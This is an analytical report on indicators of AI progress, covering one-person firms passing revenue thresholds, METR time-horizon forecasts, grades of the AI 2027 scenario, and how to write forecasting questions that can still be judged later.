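For example, a firm could count as small if it has at most five workers, and the threshold could be $1 million in its second year, in 2025 prices. With a limit of one worker, a firm would drop out as soon as it hired anybody. A limit of five would keep firms like Claire Vo's software company, which she ran alone for nine months before hiring an engineer.

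The revenue threshold has to rise with prices. US consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 2019 and 2025, so a fixed threshold of $1 million became easier to reach. Contractors have to count as well:

workers = owners + employees + contractor fees / typical full-time pay

A lone owner who pays contractors $300,000 a year, at a typical $100,000 each, has a firm of four if the contractors are counted. Dan Sutera, a start-up founder whom Confino interviewed, would add a caveat to any claim of a one-person unicorn that depended on contractors. Some software firms that Every mentions have $1 million to $10 million in recurring revenue and no full-time employees, but their owners hire part-time developers.

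Contractors matter at ordinary solo firms too. The payroll company Gusto estimates in *Not So Solo* that American businesses without employees pay contractors about $72 billion a year. That averages only $2,400 for each of roughly 30 million businesses, but about a quarter of solo owners spend more than 25% of their revenue on contractors. At a firm with $1 million in sales, 25% would pay for two or three full-time people.

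The choice of denominator can reverse the trend. Wink reports that solo filings doubled while the number of full-time owners stayed flat, which suggests that many of the new filings are side businesses. If 1,000 small firms passed the threshold in 2019 and 1,500 do so now, and filings doubled over the same period, the number passing would have fallen by 25% per filing but risen by 50% per full-time owner.

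| Denominator | 2019 | Now | Share in 2019 | Share now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All solo filings | 1 million | 2 million | 0.10% | 0.075% |
| Full-time owners | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0.20% | 0.30% |

The share falls by a quarter on one basis and rises by half on the other. Full-time owners are the better basis for studying serious businesses, but a side business that passes the threshold should also count, so an annual report should give both figures.

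A strong economy would raise the share even without better agents. To allow for this, the report could also show what proportion of all new firms above the threshold are small. Agents that replace staff should raise this proportion, whereas a boom helps firms of every size. Separate figures for firms that sell AI, and for trades such as plumbing where agents can do little of the work, would help identify the cause.

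### Where the numbers could come from

The United States already collects much of the necessary data. Firms without employees made up more than three-quarters of American businesses, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Rise in Self-Employed Challenges the Common Wisdom* (2019). But the Bureau's figures for the most successful of these firms are not directly comparable before and after 2022. Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank (2026) explain in *The age of the solopreneur* that until then, the Bureau assumed any business above a certain revenue must have employees and classified it as an employer. It then raised the revenue limits, and the number of high-revenue businesses without employees rose sharply, partly because of the new rule.

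The Bureau's more frequent series on business applications can't fill the gap, because people apply before they sell anything and the series doesn't identify solo firms. *Business owners and the self-employed* (Goetz, Hyatt and colleagues, 2025) describes a better basis, a database that links businesses without employees to their owners over time. It shows how many owners also hold a job, which would separate side businesses from full-time ones. Tax records could add data on contractors, since American businesses report many contractor payments to the tax authority, though generally not payments to corporations or to foreign contractors working abroad.

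Payments companies can publish data sooner. Tedeschi and his co-authors work for Stripe, which processes online payments and benefits when more people start businesses. The table combines their figures with Stripe's counts of solo operators, as reported in the Wall Street Journal story.

| Stripe's measure | Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo operators above $1 million in revenue | 2023 to 2025 | 2× | 24 months |
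| Solo operators above $10 million | 2023 to 2025 | nearly 3× | about 15 months |
| Share of all new businesses that reach $1 million within a year | 2023 to 2025 | about 1.3× | 63 months |
| The same share | 2019 to 2023 | about 2.3× | 40 months |

The counts grow when Stripe gains customers, but the share doesn't necessarily. The share grew more slowly after 2023 than before, the opposite of what one would expect if agents were already transforming new businesses. This is weak evidence, because inflation and the pandemic's shift to online shopping probably raised the earlier figure, the share covers firms of every size, and businesses that joined in late 2025 hadn't had a full year when Stripe published its results in June 2026.

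Among start-ups with a single founder, the top earners can also be very unrepresentative of the rest. Stripe's *Solo founding is at an all-time high* reports that single-founder start-ups' median revenue in their first six months fell by 23% in 2025, while revenue at the top tenth rose by 19%. The top tenth now earn 61 times as much as the median, up from 34 times four years earlier. If the figures are comparable, the ratio was about 39 in 2024, so most of the increase happened in a single year. Agents may help the best founders most, or they may attract many beginners who earn little and pull down the median.

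Stripe can't tell solo businesses from employers when they sign up, so its counts of solo operators must depend on some other way of identifying them. It could ask every new customer how many people work in the business, including contractors, and ask again a year later. Even then, the share of businesses that reach a threshold in their second year would take about two years to measure, so it could confirm a change in the economy but would give little early warning of one.

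## Forecasts and expert judgement as a check on the pace

People judge whether a measured pace is fast or slow by comparing it with what they expected, and they often misremember their expectations. A dated forecast records the expectation in advance as a predicted value for an indicator at a future date, ideally with a range. The range shows how surprising a miss is. If a forecaster gives a 20th and an 80th percentile, two results in five should fall outside them even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

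Progress can beat a forecast without accelerating. Suppose an indicator starts at one hour and doubles every four months, while a forecaster expects it to double every seven months. After one year it stands at 8 hours instead of the expected 3.3, and after two years at 64 instead of 11. The gap widens even though the doubling time stays the same. Progress can also accelerate and still fall short of a forecast that assumed even more acceleration. A missed forecast shows that the forecaster assumed the wrong pace, but detecting acceleration requires comparing the indicator's recent growth rate with its earlier one.

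### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. A month later, after METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she raised her guess to over 100 hours in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026).

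The table converts these values into doubling times, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025.

| Horizon at the end of 2026 | Doublings needed | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 hours (20th percentile) | 1.5 | 8.9 months |
| 24 hours (median) | 2.2 | 6.1 months |
| 40 hours (80th percentile) | 2.9 | 4.5 months |
| 100 hours (revised guess) | 4.2 | 3.1 months |

Cotra had started from the trend since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised that figure a little because recent progress might have been faster. Two weeks after her forecast, METR published recent doubling times of 131 and 89 days, which imply about 45 and 122 hours, both above her 80th percentile. Much of her surprise therefore came from the trend's start date, and her revised guess doesn't require progress faster than the 89-day trend.

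On Cotra's median path, the horizon would have reached 12 hours in late June, so Opus 4.6 was almost five months early. But the estimate for Opus 4.6 had a wide confidence interval. At the lower end, the model would have been no better than Opus 4.5, and at the upper end it would already have passed her 80th percentile for December. Cotra relied less on the estimate than on the results behind it. METR's set had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, very precisely specified jobs that would take a person weeks or months.

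The task set METR was using is unreliable above 16 hours, so it could not be used to check either 24 or 100 hours. Cotra also doubts that the time one person needs is still a good measure of difficulty for tasks that long. One person has to do a one-hour repair as a whole, but a team can divide a month-long project into parts. If agents can do the parts and coordinate them, the length of project they can handle might suddenly grow much faster, even with only a small improvement in their ability on each part. A colleague suggests measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, which is nearly the same as the time one person needs on METR's present tasks.

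Planned Obsolescence reports that Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too high for AI benchmark scores and far too low for revenue. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the odds of fully automated AI research before 2028, because progress that year hadn't been unusually fast. Revisions like this largely respond to published indicators, so treating them as further evidence of the pace would count the same data twice.

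### Grading reality against AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI automates coding and then AI research, which leads to superintelligence during 2027. Because the scenario gives dates for benchmark scores, revenue and other quantities, the group can check its predictions against what happens.

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that quantitative progress was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. In simplified form,

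pace = time the scenario takes to reach a level / time reality takes

For example, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when the scenario came out and at $500 billion in October, six months later. The leading company in the scenario reached $500 billion in June, after two months. OpenAI's valuation therefore grew at about a third of the predicted pace.

The overall percentage depends on how the authors combine the predictions. They average within categories first, which gives 58–66%. Without categories, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The authors prefer to use categories because they are more interested in what AI can do with a given amount of computing power.

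To turn a pace into a date, they stretch the time between the scenario's publication and the event:

date = 2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / pace

Here 2027 is the scenario's date for automated coding.

| Pace | Date of automated coding |
|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 |
| 75% | July 2027 |
| 84% | April 2027 |

Averaging the same predictions differently gives dates a year apart. The formula also assumes that the ratio stays constant. In February the authors expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly later, which would delay the events.

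#### What the separate markers show

The time horizon advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the originally published curve, which contained an error. Revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast.

Uplift got the lowest grade, 17%. One of the authors, replying to a critic at Second Thoughts, explained that this was mostly because they had changed their minds about the starting level. They now think AI helped researchers less in early 2025 than they had assumed, so their estimate for the end of 2025 was close to their old estimate for the start of the year. Uplift may therefore have grown at a reasonable rate from a lower base, despite the low grade.

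By August, the AI Futures Project put the pace of progress at 70–90% of the scenario's, with 75% as a working figure. If both grades were comparable, progress between January and August would have run at nearly 90% of the scenario's pace. But the project had dropped the old benchmark and computing predictions and split uplift into public and internal estimates, so part of the rise could come from the new method. A constant 75% would still mean that progress was speeding up, because it speeds up in the scenario.

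A grade below 100% can still mean that progress was faster than an author expected. According to AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the scenario's timeline resembled lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030. Progress at about 35–40% of the scenario's pace would have matched that, so 65% was faster than he expected.

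#### Three routes to one date

The project also uses horizon, uplift and revenue to forecast an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer uplift because nobody knows what time horizon such an AI would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The simple version of their uplift forecast assumes that the gain from AI, uplift minus one, grows exponentially.

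Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. The doubling applies to the uplift minus 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the threshold would be reached in May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys, after a correction for an unusually strong model, suggest a doubling time of 3.5 months, which would move the date to November 2027. A constant exaggeration in those surveys would affect the doubling time less than the level of uplift.

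All three markers gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo considers a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the authors chose the thresholds and growth rates themselves and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously confirmed their existing views.

### The update of November 2026

The project's newest forecast followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret this to mean that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Three months before the update, the chance of so large an effect by November was below 4% even under their most aggressive model.

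The August grade put progress behind the scenario and the November comparison put it ahead, partly because they used different measures. The August grade combined many markers, while the November comparison used only AI's effect on the overall pace of progress. A 1.7-fold effect on that pace is larger than a 1.7-fold gain in staff productivity. If, for instance, half of all progress came from research and half from growth in computing power, research would have to run 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast.

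All the authors now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029. Their simple extrapolations mostly fall between July 2027 and mid-2028. The median is February 2027 in the runs of their full model that match the 1.7. It is later when they also require an effect of only 1.2 in May 2026, because those runs grow more slowly.

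The surprise depends on METR's estimate of the speed-up, which METR thinks could be as low as 1.3. If 80% of that smaller speed-up came from AI, AI alone would give a speed-up of about 1.24. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so the low estimate wouldn't have surprised him. In a later issue of his newsletter, *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. On Naam's figures for real research tasks, OpenAI's agents are falling behind the *AI 2027* horizon curve too.

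### A panel with a seven-month doubling time

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey held between 20 April and 11 May. Respondents forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026, starting from 1.5 hours, and the year in which a model would reach eight hours.

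| Group | Median for the end of 2026 | Implied doubling time | Median year for 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | 2037 |

The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were close to METR's original seven-month doubling trend. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This exceeded the public's median forecast and came within about 20 minutes of the experts', with more than seven months to go. METR had tested the model in March, so the 1.5-hour figure was already out of date when the survey opened, and part of the apparent jump came from the delay in reporting.

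The experts' two medians don't fit a constant pace. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes 1.2 doublings, so at 7.1 months per doubling a model would reach 8 hours in September 2027. The experts' median date, the end of 2030, implies a doubling time of more than three years. Some experts may expect a sharp slowdown, but people also tend to answer questions about a level and a date differently, and the two medians may come from different people.

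### What AI researchers would watch

Interviews can show which observations experts consider important before anyone turns them into forecasts. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, on which AI first gets very good at coding and then takes over more of AI research. On this path, agents first speed up researchers' coding, then handle parts of a project on their own, and finally handle whole research cycles.

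In four interviews, researchers named growth in task length as a key measure. They described a path from software tasks of one or two hours to research projects of 40 hours or more. Going from two hours to 40 takes 4.3 doublings, or about 19 months if task length doubles every 131 days, as METR estimates. The researchers gave no date for reaching 40 hours, so nobody can score their answers as forecasts. They disagreed about timelines, and university researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at AI companies.

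The sample of 25 is small and selective, since 182 people received invitations and some participants recommended others. Seventeen participants expected companies or governments to keep more of the systems with advanced coding or research skills to themselves. If that happens, outsiders will have less data on these systems, and a forecast about public models could fail even while progress continues inside companies.

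### Writing questions that last

A forecast can become harder to judge when the data it relies on changes. A question on the prediction market Manifold asked whether AI would take less than a year to go from over 50% success on 15-to-60-minute tasks to over 50% on one-to-four-hour tasks. METR then changed what it reported, so the question's author substituted horizons of 30 minutes and two hours, the geometric means of the two ranges. He counted Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 29 minutes in October 2024 as the start and GPT-5 in August 2025 as the end, and proposed to resolve the question as yes. The interval was short enough that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's one-minute shortfall did not matter, but in a closer case the improvised rule could have decided the result.

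A forecasting question is more durable if it specifies its data source and version, because corrections can move a result across a threshold. METR's regularization fix would have cut a 14-hour horizon to as little as 11.2 hours. The kind of task also matters. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on certain easily checked software tasks than on METR's set. The author had expected them to be four times longer. That fivefold error equals 2.3 doublings, or ten months if horizons double every 131 days.

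Relying on a panel's verdict instead of a test also makes forecasts easier to misread. Predicting that 30% of panelists will describe progress as rapid is different from giving rapid progress a 30% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report after critics objected to how it had presented a question about panelists' future votes.

"Will METR's time horizon pass 100 hours by the end of 2027?" would not work as a forecasting question because it doesn't specify the success rate or the version, and it has no rule for readings that METR calls unreliable.

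A sounder version asks: "Will any AI model released by 31 December 2027 have a 50% time horizon at least 64 times GPT-5's?" It comes with these rules:

- Source: METR's central estimates for both models, from the same version of its task set, as published on 31 March 2028.
- Saturation: if METR calls the newer model's reading unreliable, or hasn't published both values in one version, the fallback applies.
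- Fallback: the Epoch Capabilities Index. The answer is yes if a model released by the deadline leads GPT-5 by at least 1.5 times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, all in one edition.
- No data: if Epoch AI has also stopped publishing the index, the question is void.

Comparing two models in the same version removes errors that lengthen every horizon by the same factor. A 64-fold increase is six doublings. The fallback requires a gain of 30 points on the current index, which is also six doublings at five points per doubling. That conversion may not hold for much stronger models, so the fallback is an approximate substitute.

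Between GPT-5's release and the end of 2027, the leading horizon would double 6.7 times at the recent rate of once every 131 days, but only 4.4 times at the long-run rate of once every 197 days. A yes would therefore suggest that the recent pace had roughly held, but not that it had accelerated. A second question to test for acceleration could be whether the leading horizon doubled more times in 2027 than in 2026, measured on the same task set.
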